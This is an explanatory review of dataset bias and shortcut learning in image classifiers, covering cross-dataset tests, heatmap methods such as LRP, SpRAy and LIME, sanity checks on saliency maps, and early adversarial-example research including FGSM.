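Torralba and Efros extended the study of dataset bias from one benchmark to twelve. If each were a fair sample of the visual world, a computer could not tell which one a photograph came from. They took 1,000 training images from each and trained a linear SVM to name the dataset from simple descriptors, such as a bag of HOG visual words. The best classifier correctly identified the dataset for about 39% of new images, compared with 8% by guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

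Some of this was expected, since some datasets contain city scenes and others single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test on cars cropped from five datasets. The classifier still identified the right dataset 61% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Among the most recognisable cars, those from Caltech were shown from the side, those from ImageNet were racing cars, and those from LabelMe were often partly hidden by small objects.

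A recognisable dataset is a problem only if classifiers trained on it fail elsewhere. To measure this, Torralba and Efros trained classifiers on each of six datasets and tested each of them on all six. These are the results for deciding whether an image contains a car, using visual words and a non-linear SVM, as AP out of 100:

| Trained on | Tested on the same dataset | Mean over the other five |
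|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 |
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | 35.2 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 |
| Caltech 101 | 96.9 | 26.7 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 |
| Mean | 53.4 | 27.5 |

The mean falls by about half. Differences in difficulty between test sets can't explain the fall, because both means give each test set the same weight. Caltech 101 and MSRC, the two easiest sets, aren't solely responsible either, since the mean among the other four still falls from 38.7 to 22.6. HOG detectors, which also had to locate the object, lost somewhat less, falling from 72.4 to 44.8 for cars and from 71.1 to 45.6 for people.

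A classifier can score lower on another dataset because that dataset's images are harder, not because of dataset bias. The classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57.4 on ImageNet and 36.0 on PASCAL, but the one trained on PASCAL scored only 35.2 on PASCAL, so the PASCAL images were harder.

Torralba and Efros suggested four causes:

- Selection bias: collectors favour certain kinds of image, such as street scenes or whatever a keyword search returns.
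- Capture bias: photographers frame objects in similar ways. When Torralba and Efros searched Google for "mug", almost every handle pointed to the right.
- Category or label bias: classes have vague boundaries, and different people label the same thing "grass" or "lawn".
- Negative set bias: the examples of what is *not* a car cover too little of the rest of the world.

"Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias" (Torralba and Efros, 2011) separately tested negative set bias, the kind of dataset bias most closely related to shortcuts. Each car detector was trained on one dataset, then tested on that dataset's cars and on images without cars from all six datasets. AP fell from 67.6 to 53.8 for SUN09 and from 56.3 to 47.1 for PASCAL. It did not fall for ImageNet, whose negative examples were more varied, or for Caltech 101, which was probably too easy to be affected.

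They also described a case they could not test. Boats in photographs are nearly always on water, so a classifier can learn to recognize the water instead of the boat. Preventing this would take many pictures of rivers, lakes and sea without boats. Lapuschkin and colleagues later found this shortcut in a Fisher vector system.

The loss can also be expressed in training examples. If n examples from PASCAL give a certain AP on PASCAL, and it takes n/α examples from LabelMe to match it, then a LabelMe example is equivalent to α PASCAL examples. For cars, α was 0.26, so matching 1,250 PASCAL examples would take about 4,800 from LabelMe. The value was below 1 for every pair of different datasets. Torralba and Efros judged the existing datasets "better than nothing, but not by much" for training systems to use in the real world.

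A classifier can score low on another dataset without having learned a shortcut. Torralba and Efros (2011) point out that if a dataset defines a car as a racing car seen from behind, no reasonable algorithm will recognise a family saloon from the side. That failure comes from missing examples, whereas a boat classifier that relies on water has learned the wrong cue from the examples it had. Cross-dataset tables don't separate the two kinds of failure.

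### Dataset naming with modern networks

Researchers later built far larger and more varied datasets. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the naming game with three of them: YFCC, from Flickr, and CC and DataComp, from the wider web. After training on a million images from each, a CNN correctly identified the source of 84.7% of new images, compared with 33.3% by guessing. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning, who could browse labelled examples without a time limit, averaged 45.4%.

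These results don't show that learned features are more prone to dataset bias than HOG. Torralba and Efros trained their classifier to choose among twelve datasets with only 1,000 images from each, and Liu and He did not test engineered features on the newer collections. The bias clearly persisted in those collections, though, and detecting it did not require the latest network. AlexNet identified an image's source dataset with 77.8% accuracy, and a network with only 7,000 parameters reached 72.4%.

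Liu and He ruled out two simple explanations for how the network told the datasets apart. They divided YFCC at random into three pretend datasets to test whether the network had just memorised images. It could learn the division for up to 10,000 training images per set, but did no better than guessing on new images. They also degraded all the training and test images to test whether the network depended on faint traces of file compression. Accuracy was still 68.4% at 32 by 32 pixels, so much of the difference between the datasets must lie in coarser content. The volunteers mentioned people and scenery in YFCC, and white backgrounds and products in DataComp. Liu and He say that what the networks used remains largely unclear.

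Networks also still performed worse when moved between datasets. These collections have no common labels, so Liu and He trained a network without labels on each of six datasets and measured the training objective on new images from all six. On every dataset, the network trained on that dataset did best. A network trained on a mixture of all six, with the same total number of images, did best on average. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) describes how other researchers had meanwhile adopted the task of identifying which dataset an image came from as a diagnostic test for driving scenes, number plates and brain scans.

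Faint traces can still matter, even if they don't explain most of Liu and He's result. Ryan Ramos and colleagues had earlier found that vision encoders, networks that turn images into learned features that other programs use, retain information about the camera and how the file was processed. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) looked for the reason in *Invisible Shortcuts* and found that subject and equipment are correlated in the training data. In one large web collection, for example, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

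To test whether such a link is enough to create a shortcut, they recompressed ImageNet images using 22 JPEG settings, with one setting assigned to each class. An image received its class's setting with probability p, and a random setting otherwise. As p increased, the JPEG setting became easier to read from the network's features. With a strong link, accuracy fell on the original test images but rose on test images compressed by the same rule. An i.i.d. test would therefore have favoured the networks that relied most on compression.

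The natural link in ImageNet is much weaker. Stojnić and colleagues measured it at 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with about 0.8 when p is set to 0.8. The experiment shows that networks can learn this shortcut, but it is weaker evidence of how much the shortcut harms performance on ordinary photographs. Blurring images, altering their colours and converting some to grey during training greatly reduced the effect. The researchers tested only neural networks, but engineered features may also have been vulnerable, because JPEG compression can leave faint edges between blocks of pixels.

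### The network that learned the weather

A story about this kind of failure circulated long before these experiments. In a common version, the US Army trains a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network does perfectly on photographs held back from the original batch (an i.i.d. test) but no better than guessing on a new batch (an o.o.d. test). Someone then notices that all the original pictures with tanks came from cloudy days and all the others from sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

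Gwern Branwen, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected printed versions of the tank story going back to 1992 and found no original source. The versions differ on the decade, whose tanks they were, and whether the clue was clouds, shadows or how the film was developed. Citations tend to lead back to a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, in which they call the story a "legend", and to a book Hubert Dreyfus published the same year, in which he tells it without that word. Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks*, considered a report on an image collection as the source, but the story was in print before the report.

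In the early 1960s, Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall at Philco-Ford built a layered classifier that looked for tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. A report from the project describes a processing step that removes absolute brightness, so the system probably couldn't have used the weather to identify tanks.

The tank story may have started with a comment by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email, he recalled hearing a talk, some fifty years earlier, about a network that detected tanks. He had told the audience that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network might only have learned to tell bright from dim. Branwen thinks the talk was about Kanal and Randall's work and that people came to repeat Fredkin's suggestion as fact. This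 is plausible, but it relies on one old memory, and no direct evidence connects the talk to that project.

Branwen would prefer people to stop telling the story because it exaggerates a real but modest problem. Developers now routinely crop images at random and vary their brightness and colour during training, which makes average brightness a poor cue. The argument is weaker for other cues, such as background, since a cropped and recoloured cow usually still stands in a meadow. In Liu and He's experiment, such changes raised accuracy at identifying an image's source dataset from 76.8% to 84.7%.

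Branwen also notes that performance did not fall to near zero for any pair of datasets in Torralba and Efros's tables, but the scores should be compared with chance rather than with zero. Their car classification test had 50 images with cars and 1,000 without, so a random ranking would give an AP of about 5. The classifier trained on Caltech 101 scored 96.9 on Caltech 101 test images and 7.5 on those from SUN09.

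## What heatmaps showed about both kinds of system, 2013–2025

Tests on other datasets can reveal that a classifier relied on a cue that doesn't carry over, but they don't identify the cue. From 2013, researchers increasingly looked for such cues one picture at a time, using heatmaps, which are images showing how much each part of a picture contributed to the classifier's answer.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph, ran a network much like AlexNet on each altered copy, and recorded the probability of the correct class. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian, that probability fell sharply, and if the dog's ball stayed visible, the prediction changed to "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature in the last convolutional layer responded to lettering on the bodywork,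 but the probability of "car wheel" depended mostly on the wheel. A network can therefore compute a feature without using it much for a particular prediction.

This occlusion test can miss a cue when another cue supports the same answer. If a boat and the water below it are each enough for the system to answer "boat", covering either one leaves the answer unchanged.

In the blog post *Inceptionism* (2015), Google engineers Alexander Mordvintsev, Christopher Olah and Mike Tyka started from random noise and changed the pixels step by step to raise a network's score for a chosen class, while keeping neighbouring pixels similar, as in photographs. The pictures for "dumbbell" contained dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The engineers suggested that the training images might never have shown a dumbbell without someone holding it. Because the procedure adds anything that raises the score, it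 shows that arms helped, but not how much they helped or whether the network would have missed a dumbbell lying on the floor.

### The horse Hans

Researchers call a correct answer reached through a spurious cue a Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin whose owner, Wilhelm von Osten, presented him in the early 1900s as able to do arithmetic. Hans tapped out his answers with a hoof and was usually right. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported that Hans failed when he couldn't see the questioner, or when the questioner didn't know the answer. Questioners unknowingly moved their heads very slightly as the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped when they did. More sums of the usual kind would not have revealed this cue. Pfungst found it by testing Hans in conditions where the questioner's movements couldn't guide him to the right answer.

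Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, point out that whether a cue counts as a Clever Hans effect often depends on what people expect of the system and what they know about the subject. Rail tracks, for example, are fair evidence if every image the system sees in deployment contains a train, but a poor cue if it has to tell a train from an empty track.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

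Occlusion requires running the classifier again for every position of the square. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) needs only one run forwards and one backwards. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, designed it for both bags of visual words and neural networks. It treats the final score f(x) as a fixed amount and divides it among the units of the last layer, then among those of the layer before, and so on down to the pixels. The total must stay the same at every layer:

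f(x) = … = Σⱼ Rⱼ = Σᵢ Rᵢ = … = Σₚ Rₚ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j in one layer, Rᵢ that of unit i in the layer below, and Rₚ that of pixel p. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the class and negative relevance as evidence against it.

This conservation rule alone allows useless answers. Bach and colleagues give an example of a division that obeys it but assigns every pixel the same sign as the final score, so that nothing in a picture of a cat could ever count against "cat". They therefore divide each unit's relevance in the proportions in which the units below contributed to it. If unit i has the value xᵢ and its connection to unit j has the weight wᵢⱼ, its contribution is zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ, and

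Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₕ zₕⱼ) Rⱼ

where h runs over all the units that feed into j.

As an invented example, take a network with two pixels, both of value 1, and two hidden units, A and B, that turn negative results into zero. Unit A receives 1 from the first pixel and 3 from the second, which makes 4. Unit B receives 3 and −1, which makes 2. The output is 2 × A + 3 × B = 8 + 6 = 14. The backward pass runs as follows:

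1. The output's relevance is 14. Unit A contributed 8 of this and B contributed 6, so these are their relevances.
2. Unit A passes a quarter of its 8 to the first pixel and three quarters to the second, which is 2 and 6.
3. Unit B passes 3/2 of its 6 to the first pixel and −1/2 of it to the second, which is 9 and −3.
4. The first pixel ends up with 11 and the second with 3. Together they make 14 again.

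A pixel's relevance can differ from how much the score drops when that pixel is removed. If the first pixel is set to 0, unit A falls to 3 and unit B, which would fall to −1, stops at 0. The output drops by 8 to 6, although the pixel's relevance was 11. A heatmap made this way describes how one particular score came about. Finding out how a change to the picture would affect the score requires making the change and computing the score again.

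The formula also produces very large factors when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives 3 and −2.9, the sum is 0.1, and the unit passes 30 times its relevance to one input and −29 times to the other. One remedy is to add a constant ε to the size of the sum. With ε = 1, the factors shrink to about 2.7 and −2.6, but about nine tenths of the unit's relevance is lost, so the totals no longer match. Another remedy is to divide positive and negative contributions separately. LRP is therefore a family of rules, and Bach and colleagues say that different rules can satisfy the same constraints and give different results.

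### A Fisher vector system and a network on the same photographs

Lapuschkin and colleagues adapted LRP to Fisher vectors in 2016 and used it to compare an engineered system with a learned one on the test images of PASCAL VOC 2007. (Sebastian Lapuschkin is the Sebastian Bach who had introduced LRP the year before.)

The Fisher vector system computed SIFT descriptors on greyscale versions of the photographs, so it could not use colour. It made a separate Fisher vector for each of eight areas: the whole picture, three horizontal bands and four quarters. Together, these vectors gave a linear SVM roughly 330,000 numbers per picture, and the division into areas provided information about position. The network was a standard AlexNet-type model pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on PASCAL photographs.

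For the Fisher vector system, LRP first gives each entry in the vector a relevance equal to its value times its SVM weight, plus an equal share of the SVM's offset. It then divides that relevance among the SIFT descriptors according to their contributions to the entry, and spreads each descriptor's share evenly over the patch it came from. The resulting heatmaps are coarse because they can't show anything smaller than a patch.

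To test whether these heatmaps were meaningful, the researchers replaced descriptors with random ones, starting in the regions with the highest relevance, and measured the score. The score fell faster than when they replaced regions in random order. In the preprint, Lapuschkin and colleagues report that the ε rule with ε = 100 did best in this test, even though it breaks the conservation rule.

The table gives average precision for six classes and the mean over all 20, along with each system's context ratio, which measures how much it used the object's surroundings. The ratio is the average positive relevance per pixel outside the object's bounding box divided by the average inside it.

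| Class | Fisher vector, AP | Network, AP | Fisher vector, context ratio | Network, context ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 | 1.08 | 0.28 |
| Aeroplane | 79.08 | 88.08 | 0.70 | 0.09 |
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Chair | 51.92 | 51.04 | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| Car | 80.96 | 86.30 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Mean of 20 | 59.99 | 72.12 | 0.43 | 0.30 |

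The conference version gives the Fisher vector mean as 55.99, but the 20 class scores average 59.99, as in the preprint. Its context-ratio chart is easy to misread, so the values here follow the paper's text, which lists boats and aeroplanes as the classes where the Fisher vector system used the most context.

On sheep, the network scored about 24 points higher than the Fisher vector classifier. The Fisher vector heatmaps put relevance on the wool and some on the grass, while a human face in the picture counted against "sheep". The network's heatmaps followed the animal's outline. Lapuschkin and colleagues attributed most of the network's advantage to its use of shape. But they also noted that the network worked on smaller pictures, in which wool is harder to see, so the kind of features may not be the only reason for the difference. Researchers have disputed whether networks rely on shape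 since 2018.

On boats, the two systems scored only about 6 points apart, but the Fisher vector system's heatmaps highlighted the water along the bottom of the frame, while the network's highlighted the boat. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) reports that in some pictures, boats below the horizon counted against "boat" in the Fisher vector system because they hid some of the water. It also reports that the Fisher vector system classified a picture of a shipwreck on land as "aeroplane", while the wreck's outline still counted as evidence for a boat in the network. The experiment by Uijlings and colleagues suggests that the engineered features could describe a hull, but training had put large weights on water, which was nearly as good a cue in these photographs.

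For horses, the two systems' average precisions differed by about one point. The network's heatmap covered the horse, but the Fisher vector system's lay almost entirely in the bottom left corner, on a copyright tag of a kind found in about a fifth of the horse pictures. When the researchers removed the tag from a picture, the Fisher vector system no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. They then put a sports car on a green meadow, and the Fisher vector system found no horse until they pasted the tag into the corner.

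The tag experiments are the strongest evidence in the comparison because they don't depend on the heatmap being right. The heatmap was used only to choose which small part of the picture to change, and changing it changed the classifier's output. But the experiments cover only a few examples, and the tag can't explain the whole score for horses. A classifier that used only the tag would rank the tagged fifth of the horse pictures first and the rest in no useful order, so it would score far below 80.

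Uijlings and colleagues mentioned the photographer's name in 2009, although Lapuschkin and colleagues write that the tag had gone unnoticed for almost a decade. The 2009 remark evidently did not lead others to remove the pictures or check their own systems.

### What the context ratio missed

On average the Fisher vector system used more context, but its ratio was higher in only 12 of the 20 classes. Boats and aeroplanes account for more than half of the total difference. Without those two classes, the mean ratios are 0.37 for the Fisher vector system and 0.32 for the network. The network used a lot of context for chairs and sofas, which tend to appear together in cluttered rooms. Lapuschkin and colleagues also compared three networks on ImageNet and found that GoogLeNet, the deepest and most accurate, used the least context.

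The ratio measures only where the relevance lay, and some shortcuts don't depend on location. Wool lies inside the box, so the sheep detector got a low ratio of 0.25 although it did not use the shape of the sheep. The horse detector's ratio of 0.40 is unremarkable, and lower than the one for potted plants, because only some pictures have the tag. Small differences between the two columns mean little because the two kinds of heatmap were made differently. The Fisher vector heatmaps spread relevance over whole patches, which must have carried some of it across the edge of the box, while the network heatmaps used the LRP rule that separates positive from negative contributions.

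The systems had also learned from different images. The Fisher vector system had only the 5,011 training images of VOC 2007, whereas the network had ImageNet and then the training images of VOC 2012. Unless the tag was equally common in the horse images of VOC 2012, the network had less opportunity to learn it. Lapuschkin and colleagues partly attribute the difference to the training data. ImageNet contains zebras, sorrel horses and several kinds of cat, so the network already had filters for such animals and mostly had to regroup its outputs. They also point out that the Fisher vector system divided the image into eight areas, which gave the bottom left quarter its own weights and made a tag in that corner easy to learn.

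The comparison shows that a typical engineered system learned shortcuts that a typical pre-trained network did not. This is good evidence that engineered features gave no protection against shortcuts, but weaker evidence that learned features did, because the network had also been trained on more varied images. To separate the effect of the features from that of the data, one would have to train a network from scratch on the 5,011 images, or fit the Fisher vector system to a collection as varied as ImageNet.

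### Sorting thousands of heatmaps

Looking at heatmaps one at a time takes too long for a large dataset, and a cue that occurs in only a few pictures is easy to miss. In the 2019 paper, Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups a classifier's heatmaps by similarity so that a person only has to look at the groups. It works on one class at a time:

1. Compute a heatmap for every picture of the class.
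2. Shrink all of them to the same small size, such as 20 by 20.
3. Link each heatmap to the few others most like it. Write wᵢⱼ = 1 if heatmaps i and j are linked, and 0 otherwise.
4. Form the matrix L = D − W, where W holds the links and D is a diagonal matrix with the number of links of each heatmap. Compute its eigenvalues.
5. Use the smallest eigenvalues to decide how many groups there are, assign the heatmaps to groups, and look at examples from each.

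Step 5 works because of a property of L. For any list v with one number per heatmap,

vᵀLv = Σ (vᵢ − vⱼ)²

where the sum runs over all linked pairs. This is zero only if linked heatmaps always have the same number. If the heatmaps fall into three groups with no links between them, each group can have a number of its own, so there are three independent lists that give zero, and L has exactly three eigenvalues of zero. Real groups usually have a few stray links between them. Their eigenvalues are then close to zero instead of exactly zero, and a jump to clearly larger values shows where to stop counting. (The published analysis uses a rescaled version of L, so that classes of different sizes are comparable.)

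For horses, SpRAy's eigenvalues indicated four groups of heatmaps from the Fisher vector system. In one group the relevance lay on a horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other features of show jumping. In the other two it lay on the copyright tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. The network's heatmaps formed a single group. SpRAy split the tag heatmaps in two because it compares heatmaps position by position, which suggests that it finds cues with a fixed place in the frame more easily than cues that can appear anywhere.

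The surprising result was in the network's aeroplane heatmaps, whose eigenvalues had several large gaps. In one small group of these heatmaps, the relevance lay along the top and bottom edges of the picture. The network needed square input, so the researchers had scaled each photograph to 256 pixels on its longer side and filled the remaining space by copying the border pixels. A photograph of 500 by 375 pixels shrinks to 256 by 192, so copied rows fill a quarter of the square. When the aeroplane is in flight, these rows are usually plain sky, and the network had learned to treat smooth strips at the top and bottom as evidence for "aeroplane". The researchers had not noticed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

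They tested the finding by making the pictures square in other ways. For aeroplane pictures, every alternative to copying the border lowered the average aeroplane score. Random noise lowered it most and sky-blue strips least. For pictures without aeroplanes, plain strips of a suitable colour raised the score, while noise, mirrored content and cropping lowered it. The rise was larger for the roughly 3,800 wide pictures, which need strips above and below, than for the roughly 900 upright ones, which need them at the sides.

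The network also had a shortcut, in the class where its context ratio was lowest, at 0.09, although Lapuschkin and colleagues don't think it relied mainly on the strips. The researchers had added the strips themselves in a routine preparation step, so looking through the photographs in the dataset could not have revealed them.

Comparing the two systems' average precision would not have revealed the shortcuts. The scores differed most on classes such as birds, dogs and sheep, while the differences for horses, boats and aeroplanes, where the shortcuts were clearest, were unremarkable. Comparing scores on pictures with and without a suspected shortcut can also mislead. Both systems did better on horse pictures with hurdles, but according to the heatmaps, only the Fisher vector system used the hurdles, while the network responded to the jumping horse and the rider's knees.

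SpRAy still requires a lot of manual analysis. The original procedure required too much for ImageNet's thousand classes, so Anders and colleagues extended it to work at that scale. They also proposed removing a cue, once someone has found it, by adding it to training pictures of every class so that it no longer distinguishes any of them.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

A heatmap also has to make sense to the person looking at it. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin tested this in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), which introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME needs no access to a classifier's internals. It cuts a picture into patches of similar pixels, greys out random combinations of them, and records the classifier's output for each altered copy. It then fits a weighted sum to these outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily,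 and shows the patches with the largest positive weights. This extends the occlusion test from one square at a time to many patches at once.

The best-known example that Lapuschkin and colleagues mention alongside their own findings is a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow. Ribeiro and colleagues built in this flaw on purpose, though people often retell it as an accident. They trained a simple classifier on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

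"Why Should I Trust You?" (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, reports an experiment with a classifier trained to distinguish wolves from huskies. Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning saw ten of its predictions, all correct except those for a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Before seeing LIME's explanations, 10 of the 27 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After seeing the explanations for the same pictures, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

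The explanations clearly helped, but the cue was easy to spot. Snow covers a large area, has an everyday name and is an obvious thing to suspect in photos of wolves, and nearly half the students had thought of it without help. The study provides little evidence about whether people would find a cue they had no reason to suspect, which later researchers examined in blind tests.

### Checks on the heatmaps themselves

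People tend to believe a heatmap that outlines the object in an image, whether or not the network used that outline. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Julius Adebayo and colleagues, proposed two tests of whether a heatmap depends on what the network has learned. The first replaces the trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and makes a new heatmap each time. The second compares heatmaps from a normally trained network with those from a network trained on shuffled labels. If a method's heatmaps stay the same in these tests, they can't be explaining anything the network learned.

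Some popular methods failed the test, including Guided Backpropagation, which uses a modified form of the gradient. Its heatmaps barely changed when the upper layers were random. Plain gradients, which measure how much the score responds to a small change in each pixel, passed. So did Grad-CAM, which works from the last convolutional layer. Adebayo and colleagues also pointed out that some of these heatmaps look much like the output of a simple edge detector, which involves no training.

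Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly replied the same year that part of the result came from ignoring the sign of the relevance. When they kept the sign and left out pixels that received zero by construction, their own method's heatmaps for trained and random networks were uncorrelated. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) that the choice of task affected the outcome. If a picture contains only a white digit on black, for instance, almost any method will highlight the digit. Alexander Binder and colleagues, including several of LRP's inventors, objected in 2023 to randomising from the top down. The lower layers keep their trained weights, so the most active units stay most active and will probably contribute strongly to a random output as well. Some similarity between the heatmaps should therefore be expected.

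These objections weaken the tests as a way of ranking methods, but they don't show that the methods that failed are sound. Leon Sixt, Maximilian Granz and Tim Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that heatmaps from most methods like LRP, including forms of LRP itself, hardly depended on a network's later layers. This matters for the 2016 comparison because the claim that the network recognised sheep by their shape rests largely on heatmaps that followed the outline. A method that partly acts as an edge detector would produce such an outline however the network recognised the sheep.

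The Fisher vector heatmaps are less open to this criticism because their relevance starts directly from the weights of a single linear classifier, so different weights give a different heatmap. The criticism also doesn't undermine the findings about the tag and the padding, because the researchers confirmed both by changing the pictures.

### Models trained without labels

In all these cases, the cue was correlated with a class label. Many later systems first train a network on large numbers of pictures without class labels, and other developers then build classifiers on its features. Jacob Kauffmann and colleagues looked for shortcuts in such models in *Explainable AI Reveals Clever Hans Effects in Unsupervised Learning Models* (2025). Because these models have no class score to divide among the pixels, the researchers used an extension of LRP that explains why a model treats two pictures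 as similar.

One model for medical images computed the similarity between chest X-rays partly from written annotations on the film. Some general models represented photographs of fish as similar largely because people appeared in them, much as arms had appeared with the dumbbells. A classifier built on such features can inherit the shortcut even if its developers chose their own training pictures carefully. Kauffmann and colleagues found that accuracy dropped considerably when the mix of pictures changed in ways that were plausible in real use.

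They also examined programs that detect faulty products on a production line using only pictures of flawless ones as examples. One of these programs measures how much a new picture differs, pixel by pixel, from the flawless examples. It relied partly on very fine patterns that had nothing to do with the faults. When the researchers shrank the pictures with a smoother method, a change that an ordinary software update might introduce, the program missed many more faulty products. It used neither labels nor learned features, and its weakness came from the distance measure people had chosen.

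## Adversarial examples, 2013 to the present

Heatmaps led researchers to cues that anyone could recognise once they were pointed out, such as a copyright tag or a strip of copied sky. From 2013, researchers found that networks also respond to image changes that people can't see. An adversarial example is an image altered slightly to make a model misclassify it.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, began with an image x that a network f classified correctly. They picked a wrong label l and searched for the smallest change r that would make the network give that answer:

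minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l

with every pixel of x + r still in the valid range. The exact solution is hard to compute, so their program traded the size of the change against the network's error on label l until the answer flipped.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) reported that small changes to an image could make a network misclassify it, and that this worked for every image and network tested. AlexNet classified a series of altered photographs as ostriches, although they looked the same as the originals. Across 64 examples, the average change per pixel was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

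Random noise did far less harm than adversarial changes. On MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, an adversarial change of about 0.06 per pixel made a small network misread every digit. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable to people, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly.

The changes also carried over to other networks. Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into halves and trained a network on each. Changes just large enough to fool the first network fooled the second only 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for random noise of similar strength. But when they scaled the changes up to 0.1 per pixel, the second network got 43% of the digits wrong, compared with 2.7% for noise. Because the two networks shared no training images, the weakness could not come only from accidents of one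 training set.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) could not explain why adversarial examples exist. It suggested that they might be extremely rare but lie close to almost every image, much as there is a rational number near every real number. It also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could magnify a change in its input. The limits for the eight layers with weights multiply to about 790,000. A low enough product would have ruled out adversarial examples, so this result leaves them possible without proving that they exist.

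### Many small changes in one sum

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler cause. Take a linear classifier with weights w and add a change η to its input x. The new score is

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η

If each input can change by at most ε, the score rises most when inputs with positive weights increase by ε and those with negative weights decrease by ε. With n inputs and a mean absolute weight of m, the score then rises by ε × m × n.

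A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 inputs. Suppose that a linear classifier has a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and that each input changes by 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can record. If every change moves the score in the same direction, the score shifts by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. When the usual logistic function converts scores to probabilities, that is enough to go from 5% to 95%. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel out, and with weights of equal size the typical shift is only about 0.015.

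Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are designed to behave almost linearly, which makes them easy to train. To test this, they treated the network as linear around each image and shifted every pixel by a fixed amount, ε, in whichever direction increased the error. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and it takes only one step. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a visible change that leaves the digits readable, a maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the digits, and a linear classifier working directly on the pixels misclassified 99.9%.

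The linear account also explains why changes that cause errors in one network often cause them in another. Networks trained for the same task learn roughly similar weights, so a change that lines up with one set of weights tends to line up with another. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both misread an altered digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The maxout network agreed only 54.3% of the time with a radial basis function network, a much less linear model that responds only to inputs near a stored pattern. The radial basis function network misread 55.4% of the altered digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%.

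The linearity argument is exact for a linear classifier, although the number of inputs can't fully explain the vulnerability, since more inputs also produce larger scores for ordinary images. For neural networks the argument is an approximation, and researchers have challenged it. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, proposed that adversarial examples arise where the learned boundary between classes tilts until it passes close to the data. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption directly. It found that an image and its FGSM version lay in different linear regions of the network, and that the network was less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. The success of FGSM therefore doesn't show that networks are linear over the distance it moves an image.

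### Spam filters and support vector machines

Adversarial examples seemed new in 2013 mainly to researchers who worked on neural networks. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues had treated spam filtering as a game in which the spammer looks for the smallest changes that get a message past the filter. For example, a linear filter might block any message that scores above 0. If a message scores 3, adding "meeting", "regards" and two other harmless words, each with a weight of −0.8, lowers its score to −0.2. In the linear account of adversarial examples, changes add up in the same way, but there are many tiny ones instead of a few large ones. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on such attacks from early studies of simpler algorithms to deep networks.

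In 2013 Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, described a general attack on SVMs and neural networks that follows the slope of the classifier's score, as FGSM would a year later. According to *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), one of their targets was a linear SVM that classified MNIST digits. The attack lowered the score for the right class while limiting the total change to the pixels. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) adds that an attacker doesn't need to know the classifier, because examples made to fool a substitute trained on similar data can also fool the original. Szegedy and colleagues saw the same effect between networks.

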